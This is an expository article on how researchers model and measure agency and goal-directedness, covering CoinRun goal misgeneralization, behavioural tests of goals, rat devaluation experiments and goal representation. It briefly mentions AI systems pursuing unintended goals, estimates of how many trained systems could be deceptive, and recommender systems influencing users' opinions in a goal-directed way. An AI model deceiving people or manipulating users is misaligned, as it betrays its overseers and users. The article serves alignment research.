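# Goals, values and the development of agency in mechanistic models of agents

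## What a mechanistic model of an agent has to explain

Loosely defined, an agent is a system whose actions are easier to explain if we suppose that it is pursuing something. People, cats and a growing number of computer programs qualify. A mechanistic model of an agent identifies the internal parts that produce this purposeful behaviour, how they interact, and how they came to exist. Much of the recent interest in such models comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. The models matter to this field because a system's behaviour in familiar situations does not settle what it will pursue in unfamiliar ones. So far there are only partial models, which rest on a mixture of definitions, theorems, experiments on small systems and a good deal of informal argument.

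### The agent and the coin

The platform game CoinRun is a simple example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents perform on levels they did not see in training. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level. A single coin lies at the far right, and between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few levels.

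In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network on this game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The network earned 10 points for taking the coin and nothing for anything else. Its only input was the pixels on the screen. By the end of training it reached the coin reliably.

An agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may be trying to get the coin, or it may be trying to reach the right-hand end. The coin was also always next to a wall, so the agent might also be heading for the wall. Or it may have no goal at all, only a set of rules (jump when an enemy is near, otherwise keep running right) that together lead it to collect coins. All these hypotheses predict much the same button presses on the training levels, and a million more such levels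 would not help to choose between them.

When researchers move the coin away from the end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin should turn aside for it, while one heading for the end should run past. The agent that Langosco and colleagues studied generally ran past. This behavior doesn't show whether the agent represents the end of the level as a destination or merely follows rules that take it there.

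### Behaviour and mechanism

Mark Xu drew the distinction needed for this puzzle in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay he wrote while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit. He starts from an analogy with finite automata, which are abstract machines that read a string of symbols one at a time, move between a fixed set of states, and accept or reject the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts the string if any possible path ends in acceptance.

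Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, so you can't prove that a machine is nondeterministic from the strings it accepts. But the equivalent may be much larger. For example, a nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, while a deterministic one needs 1,024 states because it has to keep track of the last ten symbols.

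Xu uses this difference in size to give two senses to the claim that a machine is nondeterministic. Behaviourally, the claim holds to the extent that the nondeterministic description of the machine's inputs and outputs is the simpler one. Mechanistically, it holds if the machine's internal transitions really are nondeterministic. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one passes the behavioural test and fails the mechanistic one. (Adam Shimi, a researcher who replied to the essay, doubted that a nondeterministic mechanism makes sense in the first place. That is a fair complaint about the analogy, but the distinction survives it.)

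Goal-directedness can also be defined behaviourally or mechanistically. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if assuming it has a goal predicts its actions better than other explanations do. This is roughly what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, and formal measures of this kind of goal-directedness exist. A system is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate its internals into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues it, with the goal confined to a fairly compact part of the system.

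Xu conjectures that behaviourally goal-directed systems will also tend to be mechanistically goal-directed, at least when the goal is complicated enough and the environment diverse enough. He divides this into smaller conjectures. For instance, a system that tends to achieve its goal should contain explicit optimisation, and a system whose goal generalises well to new situations should formulate that goal in high-level concepts. He acknowledges that a large collection of heuristics might achieve complicated goals reliably, and that it is unclear how much optimisation training can store in such rules ahead of time.

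Xu gives the example of a maze-solver that might use good heuristics or might run depth-first search, which follows a corridor as far as it goes, backs up and tries the next. Shimi objected that these two programs would not behave identically in all mazes, only in the ones somebody had tried. This objection seems to mean more than Shimi made of it. Some mechanisms do match everywhere. Quicksort and bubble sort, an example from the wiki page *Behavior versus structure*, return the same sorted list for any input but get there by quite different steps. But if two mechanisms agreed on every possible input, it would matter little for safety which of them a system had. The hypotheses about the game agent disagree on inputs outside its training, and knowing the mechanism would be useful there because it would allow a prediction before anyone ran the test.

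The main conjecture, that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure under certain conditions, is still open and not yet precise enough to prove or refute. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (April 2024) asks what those conditions are. Altair defines this structure as a world-model, a planning module that uses the world-model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results. Two counterexamples show why the conditions matter. If every environment is a maze without loops, keeping to the left-hand wall always works, but nobody would call that rule an agent. And a giant look-up table could match the behaviour of any successful system by pairing each possible sequence of observations with the right action.

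Altair would rule out the wall-follower by requiring a diverse range of environments. He would rule out the table by capping the length of the system's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and so grows exponentially with time. He would like to find a function that takes the size of a system, how long it ran and how well it did, and returns the least amount of agent structure it must contain. But he has not defined "amount of agent structure". He says a disproof would excite him as much as a proof.

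### The basic frame

Most formal work on agents uses some version of a frame that Levine (2026) sets out for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*. At each time step t, the world is in a state z. The agent receives a partial and noisy observation x of this state and chooses an action a. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. In CoinRun, the state covers the position and motion of everything in the level, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the action is a button press.

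The agent's policy, π(a | h), is its rule for choosing the next action a given the history h of everything it has observed and done so far. The rule may involve chance. The CoinRun network keeps no memory between steps, so its policy depends only on the current image.

A world-model is the agent's own account of how the world works. It has an observation part, p, which gives the probability of each observation in each state (and of each state at the start), and a transition part, T, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. Together with a policy, the world-model assigns a probability to any complete course of events τ:

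Q(τ) = p(z₁) · ∏ p(xₜ | zₜ) π(aₜ | hₜ) · ∏ T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

The formula multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of every observation, action and transition along the way. It describes the future that the agent expects its policy to bring about, which may differ from the actual future. Levine gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone whose map labels a highway with the customer's address. The drone's goal is harmless, but because its map is wrong, it sets the pizza down in traffic.

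Every agent has a policy, because every agent does something. Whether a trained neural network also has a world-model is an empirical question. The CoinRun network might represent what happens when the character jumps, or it might contain only reactions to its observations.

### Reward, utility, goal, heuristic, value

Ordinary speech lets these words slide into one another, and a good deal of confusion about AI systems comes from letting them.

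Reward is a number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. In CoinRun, it is the 10 points for getting the coin. The network takes only pixels as input. The points affect it through the changes that training makes to its connections, so it doesn't follow that the trained network has points or coins as its goal. Levine notes that agents often fail to pursue the reward they were trained on, especially in environments unlike the one they were trained in.

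A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, which lets us rank choices by their expected utility. A function that assigns 1 to every playthrough in which the character touches the coin, and 0 to the rest, describes an agent that seeks the coin. A function that assigns each playthrough the character's final distance from the left edge describes an agent that seeks to go right. On the training levels, the same playthroughs score highest under both functions. An observer can use a utility function to describe an agent whether or not the agent contains anything like it.

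A goal is a representation of something to bring about, and it combines with knowledge of the world to direct action. If the coin is the game agent's goal, the network represents the coin as the thing to reach, and that same representation leads the agent to jump at a pit and climb at a ledge. A heuristic is a learned rule that links a kind of situation directly to an action, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. It doesn't require a representation of something to bring about, and it doesn't take consequences into account.

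A value is a lasting standard by which an agent forms, ranks or revises its goals, though rival definitions exist. Values are harder to illustrate with the CoinRun agent because each level contains only one thing worth doing. Suppose a more complex agent encountered levels without coins, began collecting gems there, and abandoned the gems whenever a coin appeared. Whatever led it to adopt the goal of collecting gems and rank it below collecting coins would be a candidate for a value.

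### Lists of components

Several authors have tried to list what an agent needs, and their lists overlap less than one might expect. A 2020 breakdown of goal-directedness, familiar to many alignment researchers, has six traits. The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world (self-awareness). It considers many possible courses of action, including long ones (planning), and chooses among them by their outcomes (consequentialism). Its choices respond to effects that are distant in space or time (scale). Its parts all work towards the plan it judges best (coherence), and it adapts that plan as circumstances change (flexibility). Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around congestion is slightly consequentialist but has little of the other five traits.

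Another proposal divides agency into goals, implementation capacity, situational awareness and planning capacity. To make tea, a person must want tea, have working hands and legs, know where the kettle is, and work out what to do in what order. On this view, the four need not belong to a single system. A management consultant can supply knowledge and planning for a goal that only the client has, and software might supply good plans without having goals of its own. It is doubtful that the parts separate cleanly in practice. Agents typically make plans to find things out, which ties what they know to what they want, and parts that developed together will probably work better than parts from different sources.

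Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities:

- representation of the environment, of the system's own state and of the behaviours open to it
- goal-directedness
- expectation, which assigns an expected value to each available behaviour
- decision-making
- planning and self-monitoring
- learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened
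- autonomy, the exercise of the other six more or less without outside control

They treat these as dimensions and speak of a system's "agential profile". The larva of a sponge has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, so its profile is low but not empty. They say the same of a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. A grain of sand in the current might follow the same path as the larva, but it is not an agent, because nothing inside it organises the movement around a task.

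All these lists have a place for something the system aims at, something that registers its circumstances, and a process that uses both to produce an action. Altair's values, world-model and planning module are roughly these three with nothing added. The other lists differ in what they add. Only Chai and Railton make learning a component, so the CoinRun network scores zero on that dimension if its connections stay fixed after training. Only the four-part division includes the physical or digital means to act. Only the 2020 list treats scale as a separate trait, and it could reasonably be left out. Xu argues that far-sighted agents are more dangerous than near-sighted ones but not more goal-directed, since the mechanical difference may be a single number, the rate at which the agent discounts later outcomes.

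None of these lists includes heuristics, which is odd because heuristics might explain much of the behaviour of animals and game-playing networks. Thane Ruthenis includes them in *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, where an agent midway through its development has both built-in rules and a planning loop, and the two often select different actions.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects more generally that existing accounts define agency by a capacity for certain kinds of behaviour and not by the mechanisms that generate that capacity. This is true of some recent work. For example, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) characterises agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and operating in an open environment, and an observer could check most of that from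 the outside. The objection applies only partly to the lists above. "Planning capacity", for instance, names a job that some part of the system must do but doesn't specify how that part does it.

### Two time scales

Agency also develops over time, at two speeds. The slower development comes from a selection process, meaning anything that shapes an agent from outside by keeping what performs better. Evolution does this across generations. In machine learning, the usual selection process is gradient descent, which adjusts a network's connections slightly after each batch of experience. The faster development happens within one lifetime, or one run of a trained system, when the agent changes its own behavior in response to what it encounters.

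Ruthenis, who labels his account highly speculative, has an example that shows how the two fit together. Suppose that the height of the character's jump varies from level to level. Training cannot then settle on one set of movement rules. It can, however, produce an agent that tries a jump at the start of each level, sees how high it goes, and adjusts its rules to suit. The habit of testing forms over many batches of training, and the adjustment takes a moment at the start of a level. (The CoinRun network could not do this, for lack of memory.)

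Selection and individual learning shape an agent's goals on different time scales, and they are easy to confuse. The usual mistake is to assume that an agent pursues whatever it was selected to do. Evolution favours genetic fitness, yet Langosco and colleagues point out that people mostly care about things like food and love, not the number of their descendants. An individual's aims can change again as it learns. Chai and Railton stress that humans and other natural agents revise their final goals as well as their plans, whereas the operators of current AI agents still specify most of those agents' goals. They also mention test-time training, which lets a system keep adapting during use and makes the two time scales harder to separate in AI systems than in animals.

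### Uses of a working model

A working model would let researchers predict what a system will pursue from how its developers trained it. Levine counts such a theory among the important advances still to come in AI safety. The model would also help researchers look for unintended goals before the system reached a situation where those goals mattered. Xu is interested in relaxed adversarial training, which aims to correct a system for what it would do in situations that its trainers can describe but cannot construct. This method depends on some understanding of the mechanism. Altair wants a definition of agent structure partly to improve arguments about dangerous AI. Many of these rest on informal estimates of how many of the systems that training could produce would be deceptive, and a definition might let researchers calculate this instead. If planning and goals are separable, designers could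 also try to build one without the other. Some of this may be possible without a general theory. In *We are confused about agency* (February 2026), Cole Wyeth observes that nearly all the established research agendas he knows of focus on a particular confusion about agency that seems relevant to safety.

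## Tests that attribute goals from behaviour

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer built it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what beliefs it should have in its situation and what it should want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The behavioural sense of goal-directedness rests on the intentional stance, so a system is goal-directed to the extent that attributing a goal to it helps us predict its behaviour.

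In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three examples from Dennett. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's parabolic path better than supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it takes that path and no other. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well is better described by its goal, because its mechanical description is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. Orseau and colleagues note that this holds even for AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. So the intentional stance can be useful even for a purely reactive system.

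Dennett's criterion doesn't specify how much attributing a goal must help predict behaviour, or how to measure that help. Three groups of researchers have tried to make the criterion precise.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues set two families of hypotheses against each other. A device is a rule that maps what the system has observed and done directly to its next output. An agent is a utility function together with the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for it. The observer gives each device a prior weight and calculates how probable the observed actions would be if that device had produced them. The weighted sum over all the devices is M_d, and the same sum over all the agents is M_g. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

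P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

To calculate M_g, the observer has to know what a system with each candidate goal would do, so it first works out the best action in every position for each goal. To allow for imperfect agents, the calculation assumes that each one takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and it averages over the possible values of ε.

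Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's moves depended only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Under each agent hypothesis, its goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses made its path over 900 times more probable than the device hypotheses did. It was also classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because reaching the balloon at all was difficult. A triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device, as was one that moved at random for 100 steps. The random triangle's probability of being a device was 0.92, although both families of hypotheses explained its path badly.

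In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the agent hypotheses allowed only one goal per path, the device explanation won easily. When they allowed an occasional change of goal, the agent explanation won by an even larger margin.

The result therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but one could also say that it wanted to avoid walls, a goal that was not on the list. Considering every computable device, with more weight on shorter programs, doesn't solve the problem. Some of these programs are interpreters that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter to the description. This limits the evidence for "agent", however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the observer could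 also penalise devices for their computing time. But the agents' planning time would not be penalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent unless the observer penalises agents as well.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. On the training levels of the coin game, the method could not distinguish wanting the coin from wanting to reach the right-hand end, because both goals make the same actions equally probable.

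### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function lets us predict its choices better than chance.

For this we need a model of how an imperfect optimiser behaves. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) This assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. When the system makes a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

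π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s])

where β measures how rational the system is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. A negative β describes a system that tends to choose the worst option. The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of options and the average runs over what the system really does. If it makes several decisions, we add up the terms.

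In a one-move version of the coin game, the coin is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the agent sees it and goes towards it 90% of the time. Reaching the coin is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The β that best predicts this agent is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, because the resulting policy also reaches the coin 90% of the time. The average log-probability of its predictions is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325. For random guessing, it is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The agent's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). An agent that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and one that moves at random scores 0. In the paper's example, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

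An agent that moves away from the coin 90% of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the result came about by accident. Anyone who objects can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

The measure has some desirable properties. Doubling all the utilities does not change it, and a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot influence. It also accounts for difficulty. More policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the system is trying. MacDermott and colleagues calculated optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they widened the target from one square to three, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8. When they had the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed above 32 throughout, because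 the optimal policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like the pursuit of a narrower target.

They also prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through some intermediate variable, its score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome. On the training levels of CoinRun, whether the character gets the coin depends entirely on whether it reaches the end. The network's score for reaching the end must therefore be at least as high as its score for getting the coin, even if its goal is to get the coin.

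The score also depends on the variables we choose to measure. If we ask whether a system is pursuing its own outputs, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model against the text it writes tells us little. If we leave out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low, so a low score doesn't show that the system lacks goals. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides.

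Another limitation is that the score describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can differ in their first move, end up in different parts of the environment and receive very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues thought that knowledge of the mechanism might help with both problems, but considered behavioural methods more tractable for the time being.

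### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper objects to an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues on the grounds that a method that considers only what a system does may mistake a rock for an agent. If the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, it is optimal for stopping the water. Under the paper's own definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

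Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenter reverses the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the experimenter instead changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the opposite way from its choice.

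The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter decides whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it goes. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the mouse keeps adapting to changes in the supply of cheese after the experimenter has stopped the cheese from affecting anything else, it wants the cheese for its own sake.

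This test is better than watching more of the same behaviour because it separates hypotheses that all fit the behaviour so far. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and the right goals, given five assumptions. The assumptions are demanding, since the agents must respond optimally to every change and the experimenter must be able to alter every relationship in the model. One of the assumptions fails when a human and a robot share a utility function, and the procedure then merges them into a single agent.

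MacDermott, who co-wrote this paper, later criticised it with colleagues. The procedure requires someone to label some variables in advance as mechanisms, such as the rule by which the mouse chooses, and others as ordinary events, such as the choice itself. When MacDermott and colleagues describe essentially the same mouse without those labels, the procedure no longer finds an agent. It also gives only a yes or no answer, and they doubt that it would be easy to apply in practice. They acknowledge that, unlike MEG, it takes changed circumstances into account.

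### The thermostat and its designer

Kenton and colleagues also apply their test to a thermostat. Suppose somebody replaces the heater with an air conditioner without changing the thermostat. When the room falls below the set temperature, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on. The room gets colder, so the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so by their definition it is not an agent.

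But if the designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have made the thermostat work the other way round, so the thermostat and its designers together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only if we include the process that created it. They treat trained networks the same way. A network with fixed connections generally fails the test, but the network and its training process together pass it, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

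Kenton and colleagues think that an analysis of a system should often include the process that created it, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. One example is a system that recommends content. Other researchers had proposed to stop such systems from manipulating users by rewarding the systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. But if the developers fit that model to past data about users, a change in how people react to the content will change the model, and so change what the system learns to recommend. Kenton and colleagues argue that the system is then influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, and that an analysis of the finished system alone could miss this.

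The coin agent shows the danger of counting too much as part of the system being tested. If the developers had put the coin somewhere else during training, training would presumably have produced a network that went there. The network and its training process together therefore adapt to the coin's position, and the test identifies the coin as their goal. But when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the trained network generally ran past it. To predict what a finished system will do, we should count only adaptation by the system itself. What its designers or its training would have done differently helps to explain where its behaviour came from.

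It isn't always obvious what counts as the system itself adapting. A sensible test is to give the system a chance to discover the change and then see whether it acts differently. Ruthenis's imagined game-player would pass, since it tries a jump at the start of each level and adjusts its movements to the result. Its connections stay fixed, and so does its policy, if the policy is a rule that takes account of everything it has seen so far. Denying that it adapts for this reason seems too strict, since a person's way of learning from experience might be just as fixed.

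### Goals and habits in animals

Psychologists have used a related test, reward devaluation, on animals for decades. They change how much an animal wants the result of an action, without changing the action or the result. This distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits, which are responses that a situation triggers regardless of what they will achieve.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. The rats also received a second kind of pellet whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made one of the two foods unpleasant by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

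Rats that had learned to dislike the food from the lever pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness by itself doesn't explain the difference. The experimenters withheld food in the final test so that no rat would ever have pressed the lever and got food it disliked. The rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the food, because a habit of pressing would not have changed.

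*Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams, 1982) compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Once the food had become unpleasant, the rats with less training pressed less, but those with more training pressed about as much as before. The usual interpretation is that practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit. An observer who watched only the training would have seen both groups pressing a lever for food.

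This effect of extra training has proved hard to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reports five failed attempts: two tasks in which people avoided something unpleasant, one in which they worked for rewards, and two repetitions of the only published experiment that had found the effect in humans. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to a change in the value of the result in any of the five. People may still form habits that these tasks are poor at detecting, and a few days in a laboratory may be too short for a habit to overcome a participant's intention to follow the instructions. But we can't assume that practice turns goal-directed behaviour into habit at the rate the rat experiments suggest. The results also make failures of the test harder to interpret, because a person with weak goal-directed control may fail to adjust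 even without a strong habit.

Devaluation would be difficult to try on the CoinRun network. The rats learned that the food was bad and remembered it, but a network with fixed connections and no memory cannot learn that coins have become bad. It would behave as before whether or not it represented the coin as a goal.

### The same behaviour with different goals

So far we have assumed that we know roughly how well a system pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where we don't. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the system wants, and a planner, which turns that reward function into a policy. Their planner includes all the system's biases and mistakes, so it is broader than a process that searches for good actions.

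Suppose that a player reaches a fork with a coin on the left and a gem on the right, and always goes left. Here are three explanations:

- The player wants coins and chooses what it wants most.
- The player wants gems and chooses what it wants least.
- The player wants nothing and goes left whatever is there.

All three predict the same choice every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general case, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who already knows the complete policy and how the environment works.

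Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out the second and third explanations, silly as they seem, by preferring the simplest one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy are enough to reconstruct it, since we only have to run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But we can turn the policy into an explanation like the third with very little extra code, by using the policy as the planner and setting all the rewards to zero. That explanation is therefore always among the simplest. The same is true of an explanation that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else.

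If a planner and a reward function together fit a person's behaviour, the pair we get by negating both also fits. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether the person wants something or wants its opposite.

These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the silly ones, so that a preference for simplicity would mislead us. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as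 a bias also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

The problem matters in practice because researchers have hoped that AI systems could learn what people want by watching them. Somebody who keeps smoking may want to smoke, or may want to stop but fail. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a system could do if it made no assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Whatever the system did, under some reward function that it couldn't rule out, it would fall short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

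They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People attribute wants and mistakes to each other all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A machine would need some of these too. The three formal tests already contain such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes a best action, and Kenton and colleagues assume that it always does. MacDermott and colleagues assume that an agent's mistakes are as random as its level of success allows, and they leave open whether it is seeking the target or avoiding it. These assumptions seem reasonable for a simple game-player but are more doubtful for people, who make systematic mistakes.

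Richer behavioural evidence only partly removes the difficulty. An observer can recover parts of an agent's world-model by changing its environment in many ways and recording its choices, but the algorithm for this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) takes the agent's utility function as given. Evidence about mechanisms might help more, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers an observer who knows only the policy. If we looked inside the player at the fork, we could see whether it compared the coin with the gem or just went left. We might still have to choose between saying that it maximises a number and that it minimises the number's negative, but that choice seems harmless because both descriptions fit the same parts and predict the same actions.

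### Agency and frames of reference

The most general objection to these tests is that there may be no fact about a system's goals until the observer has made some choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal, and argue that each of these four properties depends on a choice.

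The boundary is the easiest case. When a person explores with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Likewise, we can draw the boundary of a game-playing program around the whole neural network or only around its last few layers. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that whether their own test finds a decision, and what it identifies as the goal, depends on which variables are in the model. If the modeller leaves out what an agent ultimately wants, the test will label the causes of that thing as the agent's goals.

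Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees might have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule these out, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. Adaptation raises a similar problem. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it produces different actions for different observations, but it always responds to the same observation in the same way, so in another sense it doesn't adapt.

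Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. Their conclusion covers every measurement of agency in any system, but they support only the claim that some systems, or nearly all, look different in different frames.

Agency can be relative to a frame without the frame being arbitrary. Speed is relative too, but once we have chosen a frame, there is a right answer about how fast a train is moving. Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose. If an observer's model leaves out what an agent wants, adding it will improve the observer's predictions. The goal we invented for the rock doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, although they say it is unclear which principles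 of choice are defensible.

A related argument is that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in nature whatever our interests are. Gold is the standard example of a natural kind, since every atom of gold has 79 protons and this explains how gold behaves. If whether something is an agent depends on how we choose to describe it, agents do not seem to form such a category. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) comes close to this position. It treats the intentional stance as optional, holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and questions whether we can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

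The more modest of two replies is that a category can be useful without being a natural kind. What counts as a weed depends on what gardeners want, yet gardeners still make good predictions with the category. If attributing a goal to a system lets us predict what it will do when we move the coin, that may be all a safety researcher needs.

The more ambitious reply is that agency might resemble a biological species, whose boundaries are unclear but whose members share many features for a common reason. Perhaps systems that pursue goals successfully in varied environments tend to have a world-model, a planner and a represented goal because this is an efficient way to succeed. Agents would then share a structure that didn't depend on the observer. This is roughly the conjecture that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and behavioural tests alone can't settle it.

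## The forms in which a goal can be represented

An agent that represents a goal must store it in some form, such as a score for every outcome, a condition to make true, or a short program. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare these forms using the distinction in linguistics between a sentence's form and its meaning. "Ann sold Bob the car" and "Bob bought the car from Ann" differ in form but have the same meaning. Similarly, a goal's form is how the agent writes it and the rules for combining it with other goals, while its meaning is how it ranks possible behaviours.

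Eating out less and cooking at home more are roughly the same goal in two forms. But the second may be a better starting point for a plan, since it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of every restaurant to avoid.

### Combining goals and combining behaviours

Goals combine with each other and with knowledge of the world. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will train, but will increase the distance gradually.

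Combining the behaviours that serve each goal can give a different result from combining the goals themselves. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat that has a big cheese straight ahead of it, a small blue cheese off to one side and a small pink cheese off to the other. The best path to the big and blue cheeses bends towards the blue one, and the best path to the big and pink cheeses bends the other way. Averaging the two paths sends the rat straight ahead, past both small cheeses. If the rat instead combines the goals before choosing a path, it collects both small cheeses on its way to the big one.

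One possible test of whether a system represents its goals is to give it two familiar goals at once. Heuristics are stored behaviours, so a system made only of heuristics can only combine the paths it has stored for each goal, while a system that represents its goals can combine the goals themselves and plan a new path. A rich enough set of heuristics might still pass the test.

### Utility functions

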